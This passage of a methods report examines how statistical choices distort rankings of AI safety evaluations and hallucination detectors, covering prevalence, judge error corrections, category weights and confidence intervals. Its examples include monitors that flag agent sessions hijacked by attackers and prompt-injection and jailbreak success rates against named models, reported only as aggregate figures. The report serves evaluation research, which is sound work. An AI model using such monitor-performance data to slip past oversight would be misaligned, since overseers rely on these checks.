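The reversal is fragile. Each result comes from a single training run. When Gupta and Buscaldi trained the MLP on a random selection of the model's layers instead of the ones they had chosen, its AUPRC rose to 0.380 and its AUROC fell to 0.854, both larger changes than the gaps between the MLP and the BERT-CRF. The rankings on both metrics also flip for the later tokens of a hallucinated span, which make up 27% of the test set. There, the BERT-CRF has the higher AUROC (0.735 to 0.716) but the lower AUPRC (0.446 to 0.460).

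### Comparing AUPRC between generators

Gupta and Buscaldi also tested detectors on answers from a larger model, Mistral 7B, where only 0.5% of tokens begin a hallucination. The MLP's AUPRC is 0.172 on Mistral's answers, about 36 times the score for guessing, and 0.330 on SmolLM2's, about 14 times the score for guessing there. Hallucinations therefore look harder to find in Mistral's answers when judged by AUPRC alone, but easier when AUPRC is compared with guessing.

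Neither comparison is sound. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the score expected from guessing from AUPRC, dividing AUPRC by that score, and rescaling AUPRC to run from guessing to perfect detection. None of these removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each detector's precision-recall curve.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers asked five models that read both images and text the same 4,392 questions about pictures of the digestive tract, then ran nine hallucination detectors on the answers. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 44.1% to 76.5%. The table shows two of the detectors.

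| Detector | Generator | Hallucination rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.370 | 0.731 |
| RadFlag | Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.453 | 0.393 |
| ReXTrust | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 0.799 | 0.922 |
| ReXTrust | Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.914 | 0.889 |

RadFlag does worse than guessing on MedGemma-4B. Its AUPRC of 0.731 still looks respectable because more than three-quarters of the answers are hallucinations, so almost any set of flags would be mostly right. On Lingshu-32B, its AUROC is higher, but its AUPRC is only a little more than half as large.

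ReXTrust separates errors from correct answers much better on Lingshu than on LLaVA, but its AUPRC is higher on LLaVA because LLaVA makes far more errors. A hospital that compared the AUPRC figures could wrongly conclude that LLaVA's mistakes are easier to catch.

For this reason, Lawal and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure and treat AUPRC as comparable only between detectors on the same model. On Lingshu, for example, a detector that takes the highest entropy of any token and one that averages entropy over the answer have nearly the same AUROC (0.747 and 0.746), but their AUPRCs are 0.620 and 0.748. The averaging detector is much better at ranking hallucinations at the top.

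Prevalence in this benchmark also depends on a threshold. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and Lawal and colleagues count any score below 1 as a hallucination. A lower threshold would reduce the hallucination rates and therefore the AUPRC for guessing.

Hallucination rates can differ even more between topics than between generators. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions and 93% of questions designed to attract false answers. Random guessing would have an AUPRC of 0.025 on the first set and 0.93 on the second.

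### Re-weighting a test to the expected prevalence

An evaluator who knows roughly how common errors will be in use can correct for the difference between use and the test without running a new test. The evaluator weights each error by the share of errors expected in use divided by the share of errors in the test, and weights non-errors in the same way.

Suppose an evaluator tests Detectors X and Y on 500 errors and 500 non-errors, but expects only 2% of items in actual use to be errors. To match that rate, each error counts as 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 items and each non-error as 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 items. Y flags 350 errors and 5 non-errors, which count as 14 and 9.8 items, so its precision is 14 ÷ 23.8, or 59%. Without weighting, its precision is 99%.

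AUPRC can be corrected too, by recalculating precision at every threshold with the expected prevalence. This works where subtracting or dividing fails, because it uses the individual scores. Lawal and colleagues could use it to compare all five generators at the same hallucination rate.

Abbasi and colleagues did this for detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and flag sessions in which an attacker has taken control. Half of the sessions in their main test were attacks. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then re-weighted the results to a 2% attack rate.

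| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC at 2% | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, reads the sequence of actions | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| LR-C, uses tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| AlignmentCheck, a language model as monitor | 0.856 | 0.089 | 77% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| LR-B, uses behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 80% | 28.4% | 5.4% |

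At a 2% attack rate, LR-C raises about 12 false alarms for every real attack, even though its AUROC of 0.879 looks good and about 80% of its flags are right on the unweighted test.

AlignmentCheck beats LR-B on AUROC and on precision at the thresholds Abbasi and colleagues chose, but loses to it on re-weighted AUPRC. The ranking changes because AlignmentCheck's precision is about the same at most thresholds, so making it stricter would hardly help. LR-B's precision is poor at the chosen threshold but improves a lot at stricter ones. Even a correctly weighted AUPRC isn't enough to choose between them, because a team that needs to catch most attacks should prefer AlignmentCheck and a team that can investigate only a few sessions should prefer LR-B.

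Re-weighting test results to make unsafe items rarer doesn't always change which method scores better. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compares using the single best prompt with averaging over several prompts to get an unsafe-content probability from models that read images and text. About 40% of the test items were unsafe. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, averaging scored better in 13 of 14 comparisons after re-weighting to 10% unsafe, and in 12 of 14 at 5%.

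### What re-weighting assumes

The method assumes that errors and non-errors in use resemble those in the test, and that only their proportions differ. That can easily be wrong, and a different mix of harmless sessions can change precision threefold even if the attack rate stays the same. LR-C wrongly flags 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all of them are hard.

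A detector's predictions can also reflect how common errors were in its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a detector trained on a dataset in which 96% of examples contain hallucinations. It predicted far too many hallucinations on question-answering data where they were rare. Re-weighting would show how much those false alarms matter, but reducing them would still require retraining the detector or raising its threshold.

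*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a prevalence of 8%. Its targets are at least 75% recall and at least 70% precision, and none of the models it tests meets both. At that prevalence, a monitor with 75% recall would need a false positive rate below about 2.8% to reach 70% precision.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recorded predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would produce several kinds of unsafe output, and compared them with the rates in real use between one and three weeks after its release. The predictions were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would still hold.

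For a system already in use, people can label a random sample of its outputs. If they find 10 errors in 1,000, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. For the detector at the start of this section, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that range puts precision between 8% and 25%. The evaluator should report the whole range.

Estimating the false positive rate also takes a large sample, because re-weighting magnifies any error in the estimate. In the test of X and Y, one more false alarm from Y would lower its re-weighted precision from 59% to 54%. Another of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But a detector with a false positive rate of 0.4% could also raise none in a sample of that size. Its precision would be about 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and about 15% if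 0.1% were.

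## Correcting for a judge that errs more on some models

When a detector acts as the judge, each of its false alarms counts as an error by the model being judged. If the judge raises more false alarms on one model than on another, the safer model can rank below the less safe one.

Let π again be the true error rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, all measured on one model's responses. Adding the judge's correct flags to its false alarms gives the rate it reports:

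measured rate = πR + (1 − π)F

Suppose Model A makes an error in 1% of its responses and Model B in 2%. The judge's recall is 90% for both, but its false positive rate is 3% on A's responses and 1% on B's.

| | True error rate | Errors the judge finds | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 0.90% | 2.97% | 3.9% |
| Model B | 2% | 1.80% | 0.98% | 2.8% |

B looks safer even though it makes twice as many errors. This reversal is a mistake, unlike one between claim rates and response rates, where both rankings can be right.

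The mistake is easy to make when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 1%, raising the judge's false positive rate by one point adds 0.99 points to the measured rate, while lowering its recall by one point subtracts only 0.01. Given the judge's recall and false positive rate on model A, false alarms outnumber the errors it finds when the true error rate is below about 3.2%.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), people labelled 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for four kinds of harm. Of the resulting 5,000 labels, about 146 (2.9%) marked harm. A grader built on GPT-5 caught 70 of these and raised 233 false alarms, so it would report a rate of 6.1%, about double the true rate.

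A grader built on DeepSeek V3.1 correctly flagged only about 47 cases and raised about 74 false alarms, which would give a measured rate of 2.4%. This is close to the true rate only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same on a model with a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would be about 4.6%.

### Models that judges misread

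A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

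Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case documented by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose rule-based and GPT-4 judges often misread Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models, so it made Claude 2.1 in particular look less safe than it was. Mazeika and colleagues found lower attack success rates when models wrote more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues think a plausible reason is that the judge's error rate also changes with response length.

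*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on responses from four open models. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses to unaltered harmful requests, one widely used judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B, where guessing would score 50%. These accuracies are lower than a judge would ordinarily achieve, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. They still show that a judge's accuracy on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

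### Detectors tested against bad labels

Rankings of detectors have the same weakness, since test labels often come from an automatic rule. Many researchers label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is too low. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested six detectors after replacing these labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed better with human judgments. The table gives each detector's AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, averaged over three question-answering datasets.

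| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

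Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, moves from third to first on Llama and from second to first on Mistral. On Llama, eRank drops from first to fourth. Perplexity has the largest single drop in score, falling 31% from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one dataset. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the original one.

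Answer length seems to explain much of the change. In one set of Mistral's answers, every answer longer than 100 tokens fell below the overlap cut-off, whether or not it was correct. Eigenscore and eRank, which analyse a model's internal activations, correlate strongly with answer length on Mistral (0.89 and 0.80). They could therefore agree with the overlap labels even when those labels wrongly marked long, correct answers as hallucinations.

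The new labels also contain errors. Three people checked each of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. They confirmed 74% of the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini had marked and 40% of those that word overlap had marked. The new ranking of detectors is more believable than the old one, but detectors ranked close together could change places again with human labels.

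### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows R and F, rearranging the formula for the measured rate recovers the true rate:

π = (measured rate − F) ÷ (R − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that R is greater than F. The correction gives (3.87 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 1%, for Model A and (2.78 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 2%, for Model B. This restores the right order.

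Several recent papers apply this correction to language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates, as here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the average bias for all six. With some other judges, the raw verdicts ranked the models differently from the human votes, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the human one. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models that are nearly tied.

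The intervals are wide partly because R and F are estimates, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and the evaluator estimates the false positive rate at 2% when it is actually 3%. The corrected error rate is then too high by 1.1 percentage points if recall is 90%, 1.9 points if recall is 53%, and 9 points if recall is 13%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance. In the terms used here, with m for the measured rate over n judged responses, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of errors and non-errors that people have labelled, it is approximately

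variance = [m(1 − m) ÷ n + π²R(1 − R) ÷ n₁ + (1 − π)²F(1 − F) ÷ n₀] ÷ (R − F)²

The variance grows without limit as recall approaches the false positive rate, because the divisor approaches zero. Judging more responses shrinks only the variance term that contains n, so it can't make up for too few human labels.

The correction for each model also has to use labels from that model. If the evaluator pooled labels from A and B and used the average false positive rate of 2% for both, the corrected rates would be 2.1% for A and 0.9% for B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would be slightly larger than before the correction.

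*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of labels for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

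The underlying problem was the judge, whose R − F was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends reporting R − F for every model, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim when R − F is small or varies between models.

### How many labels rare errors need

The variance formula multiplies the uncertainty in recall by π², so when errors are rare, the uncertainty in F matters most. With 200 labelled non-errors for Model A, F alone would contribute a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the true error rate. Estimating recall from ten labelled errors would contribute only about 0.1 points, but people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen responses from A to find ten errors.

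Evaluators can also use the labels differently. They could ignore the judge and report the error rate people find in a random sample. Or they could use PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from that human rate and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

If people find errors in 1.2% of the sample, and the judge flags 4.3% of the sample but only 3.9% of all responses, the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set. Multiplying that 0.4-point gap by a weight λ of 0.23, about the best value for Model A, and subtracting the result lowers the estimate to 1.1%. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human rate almost unchanged. Chen, Lu and colleagues found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI++ makes better use of labels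 than the Rogan–Gladen correction when verdicts are yes or no.

The table shows how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label from each model for the gap between A and B to just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. It assumes the judge can score an unlimited number of responses.

| Method | Human labels per model |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | about 2,070 |
| Human labels alone | about 1,130 |
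| PPI++ | about 620 |

An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap would need about twice as many in each row.

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge gets 90% of errors and 90% of non-errors right, the correction does better than the same number of human labels alone only when the true error rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the judge gets 99% of both right, the correction helps once the error rate is above about 1%. As a rough rule for rare errors, the correction is worth using only if true errors are more common than false alarms, which holds for B but not for A.

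The correction's one advantage is that it stays valid when errors are more common among the labelled responses than in the test, provided R and F are the same in both, so the evaluator can collect errors deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up. But errors collected this way may be unusually obvious, which would inflate the recall estimate. PPI++ isn't a complete remedy either. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

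A judge's recall on a very safe model may be impossible to estimate, because there may be no successful attacks for it to detect. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the judge that the research organisation FAR.AI uses to score attempts to bypass models' safeguards. It missed 25% of the successful attacks that people had identified against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% of those against Grok 4.3, with false positive rates of 4.6% and 3.0%. People also labelled 100 random attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 against GPT-5.5 and found no successes, so the judge's recall on those models is unknown. Still, zero successes in 100 attempts suggests that the true success rate against each model is below about 4%.

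Human reviewers first marked five GPT-5.5 attempts as successful, and the judge had missed all of them. When the reviewers looked again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they reclassified all five as unsuccessful. Relabelling these five attempts changed the judge's estimated recall on GPT-5.5 from 0% to unknown. Timm and colleagues relabelled only cases where the judge and the reviewers had disagreed, so the second review could only improve the judge's record.

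### Why checking the flags is not enough

The audit that takes the least work is to have people read only the responses that the judge flagged. This gives the judge's precision, and multiplying precision by the measured rate gives πR, the share of all responses that contain an error the judge caught. The results are 0.9% for A and 1.8% for B, which rank the models correctly only because the judge's recall is the same for both. If the judge caught just 40% of B's errors, B's figure would be 0.8% and B would again look safer, and the flagged responses would not reveal the lower recall on B.

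In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people checked 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request had the highest success rate before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. But nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so the corrected figures leave out every harmful response that the judge missed.

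For an audit in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people read 100 responses that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged as unsafe and 100 that it had passed. They found one false alarm among the flagged responses and 13 harmful responses among those it had passed. Checking only the flagged responses would have shown one error in 100 and missed the harmful responses that the judge had passed.

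The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, but how mild they are depends on how often the judge flags a response. If the judge flags half of the responses and 13% of the rest are harmful, the true rate is 56%, not far above the reported 50%. If it flags 5% and 13% of the rest are harmful, the true rate is 17%, more than three times the reported rate.

The same adjustment applies to recall. The judge caught 99 of the 112 harmful responses in the audit, or 88%, but it had flagged half of the audited responses. If it flags only 5% of all responses, its recall is about 29%. Timm and colleagues also balanced their Gemini and Grok samples by the judge's verdict, so the judge probably misses more than a quarter of successful attacks if it flags fewer than half of all attempts.

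If a judge flags nothing, there are no flags to check. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled responses.

The evaluator therefore needs people to read unflagged responses from every model, which is slow when errors are rare. The judge misses an error in only 0.1% of Model A's responses, so people would have to read nearly 1,000 unflagged ones to expect to find one missed error. If the judge gives scores, the evaluator can sample more heavily from the responses just below the threshold and give each of those less weight in the estimate. The sample still needs some of the lowest-scoring responses, which the judge rated very unlikely to contain an error.

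## Testing whether the ranking survives other choices

An evaluator can test whether a ranking depends on a choice by changing the choice and ranking the models again. This requires no new tests if the evaluator has kept item-level results, with one row for every attempt at every prompt. Each row should give the model, the prompt's category, the response, the judge's score and any human label. Anyone with that file can recalculate the error rates by claim or by response, for one attempt or many, at several thresholds, and with or without a correction for the judge's mistakes. The evaluator can then publish which pairs of models change places and which choice reverses each pair.

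As with a threshold, the evaluator should decide which choices to try before seeing any results, and should try only those that some reader would have a reason to make.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish such files by default, because flaws in a test go unnoticed when readers see only average scores. It introduces a repository of more than 10.7 million responses. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* holds 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems on 270 benchmarks. Evaluators concerned that developers could train on published prompts could identify the prompts only by number and category, which would still allow most of the recalculations.

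### Category weights

Suppose a test has 900 prompts about common, minor harms and 100 about severe ones.

| | Common prompts | Severe prompts | All prompts pooled | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
| Model B | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

A looks slightly safer if the evaluator pools all the prompts, which gives the severe category a weight of 10%, but B looks much safer if the two categories count equally. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 12%, so B would have come first if the test had included 130 severe prompts instead of 100.

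Neither weighting measures harm. If 1% of requests in real use are severe, B does less harm overall as long as a severe failure is more than about 13 times as bad as a common one.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) publishes results by category, which makes it possible to check a real ranking. It tests 14 models on 2,680 harmful requests covering 335 narrow risks, grouped into 43 categories. The judge gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The overall scores appear to pool all the prompts, so categories with more prompts count for more. When every category counts equally, at least two of the 91 pairs of models change places.

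| | All prompts pooled | Average of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.564 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.58 | 0.577 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.467 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.477 |

Other pairs in the same results keep their order under any category weighting. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores at least as high as Grok 4.3 in all 43 categories, so no weighting can put Grok ahead. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 share first place with 1.00 in every category, but their scores measure the filters that blocked every request before it reached either model.

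Language weights matter more than category weights here. On the English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 and GPT-4o scores 0.56. Across all four languages in the test, GPT-4o leads 0.57 to 0.53. A company whose customers all write in English would therefore rank these two models differently from one whose customers are split equally among the four languages.

A lead can also depend on a single category. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, lists scores in four broad categories for an earlier version of the benchmark.

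| | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Claude is ahead or level in three of the four categories, but GPT-5 has the higher average because it leads by 17 points in the fourth. Claude would come first if that category's weight fell from 25% to less than about 12% and the other three shared the rest equally.

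The number of categories is a choice too. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which describes that earlier version, also reports results for 45 narrower categories and for the individual risks within them. A prompt's weight depends on the level at which results are averaged. Even averages for the narrower categories hide differences. The models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many were less likely to refuse when it concerned occupation.

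Leaving out one part of a test at a time shows how much the ranking depends on that part. Stanford's HELM Safety suite averages five tests with equal weight. One has 100 prompts (Stanford AIMS, *SimpleSafetyTests*) and another has 995 (Stanford AIMS, *Anthropic Red Team*), so a prompt in the smaller test counts about ten times as much as one in the larger test.

HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, affects the ranking most. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists results for six models, whose scores range from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench but are all at least 0.92 on the other four tests. GPT-5's average is about 0.01 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.07 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's when HarmBench is included, but all three average about 0.98 without it.

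Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page has item-level results for 81 models on its 400 prompts, so readers can check which prompts cause the differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and that the tests may be too coarse to separate them.

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes grades instead of ranks. Its benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025), pools responses from 12 hazard categories for an overall grade and also grades each hazard separately. Most grades compare a model with a reference built from two small open models. A model is graded "Very Good" if it gives at most half as many violating responses as the reference.

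The reference does better on some hazards than on others, so the same grade can mean different error rates. According to MLCommons' *Claude 3.5 Haiku 20241022 (API)* page, the cut-off for "Very Good" is 12.2% for indiscriminate weapons and 5.6% for hate. A model with violations in 10% of its responses would be "Very Good" on weapons but only "Good" on hate, so a reader shouldn't average the hazard grades.

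Broad grades avoid ranking models on tiny differences. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page gives four of its 15 systems the same grade, "Very Good". But the uncertainty from the judge's mistakes can span more than one grade.

### When one model is safer at every k

The number of attempts, k, can also change a ranking, but sometimes an evaluator can show that it doesn't. The evaluator estimates each model's chance of failing on every prompt, then sorts each model's prompts from safest to riskiest. If one model's chance of failure is no higher than the other's at any position in the list and lower at some, that model is safer for every k. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

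This is true because the any-of-k rate averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts, and that expression never falls as p rises. Replacing each probability in the riskier model's list with the one at the same position in the safer model's list lowers some terms and raises none. The two lists can have different prompts at the same position, because order doesn't affect an average.

In this example, Model D dominates Model C:

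| | Failure rate on 90% of prompts | Failure rate on the other 10% | 1 attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 26% | 98% |
| Model D | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 18% | 88% |

To check for dominance, the evaluator plots a curve for each model showing the share of prompts on which its chance of failure is above x, for every x from 0% to 100%. One model dominates another if its curve is never above the other's and is below it in some places.

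The curves cross in the earlier example, where one model fails 4% of the time on every prompt and another fails half the time on 10% of prompts. At failure rates below 4%, the first model's curve is higher, at 100% of prompts against 10%. Between 4% and 50%, it drops to zero while the second model's stays at 10%. The first model was safer on one attempt, but the second was safer on two or more.

The ranking can stay the same at every k even when the curves cross. For example, a model that fails 40% of the time on every prompt is less safe at every k than one that fails 50% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest, although their curves cross. So when curves cross, the evaluator has to calculate the any-of-k rate for each k that matters.

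The area under each curve equals the one-shot rate, so two models with the same one-shot rate have curves that either are identical or cross. A tie on one attempt is a good reason to test more, as with the randomness settings that Chouldechova and colleagues compared.

In practice, the evaluator has only estimates of these probabilities. A risky prompt can look safe after a few attempts, so the curves are least reliable near zero, where they matter most for large k.

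### Differences that could be chance

Some models change places only because they are nearly tied. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to check for this with standard statistical methods. It treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary from one sample to another, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

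If two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should compare them prompt by prompt:

standard error of the gap = √(variance of the differences on each prompt ÷ number of prompts)

Suppose Models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, and A fails on 50 while B fails on 35, a gap of 1.5 points. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 3.3 points, so the models could be equally safe. But if both models failed on 25 of the same prompts, then A alone failed on 25 and B alone on 10. Without any extra data, a paired comparison then gives an interval from 0.3 to 2.7 points, so B is probably safer.

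In the example with common and severe prompts, A's pooled lead of 0.3 points is smaller than its standard error, which is between 0.6 and 0.9 points depending on how many prompts both models fail. But A's lead on common prompts is about 2.5 standard errors, and B's lead on severe prompts is more than three. Both differences are probably real, but pooling the prompts makes the models look nearly tied.

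Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example in which 969 would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. With the correlation assumed in the example, pairing would halve the variance, not cut it by a third as Miller calculates, so about 730 questions would be enough. Smaller gaps need more questions, and the 1.5-point gap between A and B would need about 1,200 prompts for the same chance of detection.

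These calculations assume that the items are independent, but claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together. If each response has m claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight claims per response and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1. A test with 8,000 claims is then as informative as one with about 2,600 independent claims, and the standard error is about 1.8 times what the simple formula gives.

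Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, correct for this using the actual results. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, it was 1.9 times the simple one.

*AIR-BENCH Live* also clusters its prompts, with eight for each risk (two versions in four languages). If results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,680 prompts give about as much information as 865 independent ones. The standard error of the gap between two models could then be as large as 2.4 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-point lead over Kimi K2 could easily be due to chance.

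Repeated attempts at the same prompt form clusters too. A computer-use test with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios has 2,800 attempts, but if results within a scenario had a correlation of even 0.1, they would provide only about as much information as 134 independent attempts. Adding attempts can't fully replace adding prompts. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

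A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3 ÷ n, which is 1.5% after 200 trials. Two models with no failures in 200 trials are tied, though their true rates could be very different. A model with no failures in 2,000 trials has stronger evidence of safety than one with none in 200, but it isn't necessarily safer.

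This limit is also weaker when attempts are clustered. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's testers made ten prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in each of 129 browser environments, with safeguards on and extended thinking off, and none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.2% per attempt. If we more cautiously count each environment as one trial, the share of similar environments where at least one of ten such attempts would succeed is probably below 2.3%.

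Ranks need their own intervals, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get them. The evaluator draws as many prompts as the test contains, at random with repeats allowed, and ranks every model on that draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of a model's ranks is its interval. Each draw should use the same prompts for every model and take whole clusters at a time. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for average scores, whose intervals have a simple formula, but allows it for more complicated quantities, and a rank is one of these.

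In the example with common and severe prompts, A would come first in roughly two-thirds of the bootstrap draws when ranked by the pooled rate, but B would come first in more than 99% when ranked by the category average. The bootstrap understates the uncertainty in the rank of a model with no errors, because every draw also has none. The 3 ÷ n limit is a better guide to that model's uncertainty.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and saw a need to develop robust probabilistic metrics.

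### What a report has to state

For readers to check a ranking, a report should give:

- the unit of scoring, what counts as an error and the threshold
- the number of prompts, claims and attempts, and how the evaluator pooled them and counted refusals
- the result and weight for each category
- the settings and safeguards for each model
- the judge's recall and false positive rate on each model
- the uncertainty of the gaps between models, allowing for clusters
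- the item-level results, with the prompts' text removed if necessary.

Developers' spring 2026 reports on prompt injection differed even on the basic items in this list. The table is based on a comparison by VentureBeat.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Connectors to other services | No figures | Agent tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark |
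| Measure | Attack success rate | Robustness score | None | Attack success rate |
| Attempts | 1 and up to 200, depending on the test | One overall score | None | One overall rate |
| Attacks | Adapted to the model | Already known | None | From a public benchmark |
| Main result | 31.5% in the browser, or 0.5% with safeguards | 0.963 | None | 17.6%, or 1.75% with safeguards |

Anthropic gave the most detail. It reported browser results for several Claude models both by attempt and by environment, so readers can check whether the ranking of those models changes between the two. Readers would need the results for each environment to try weighting the environments differently.

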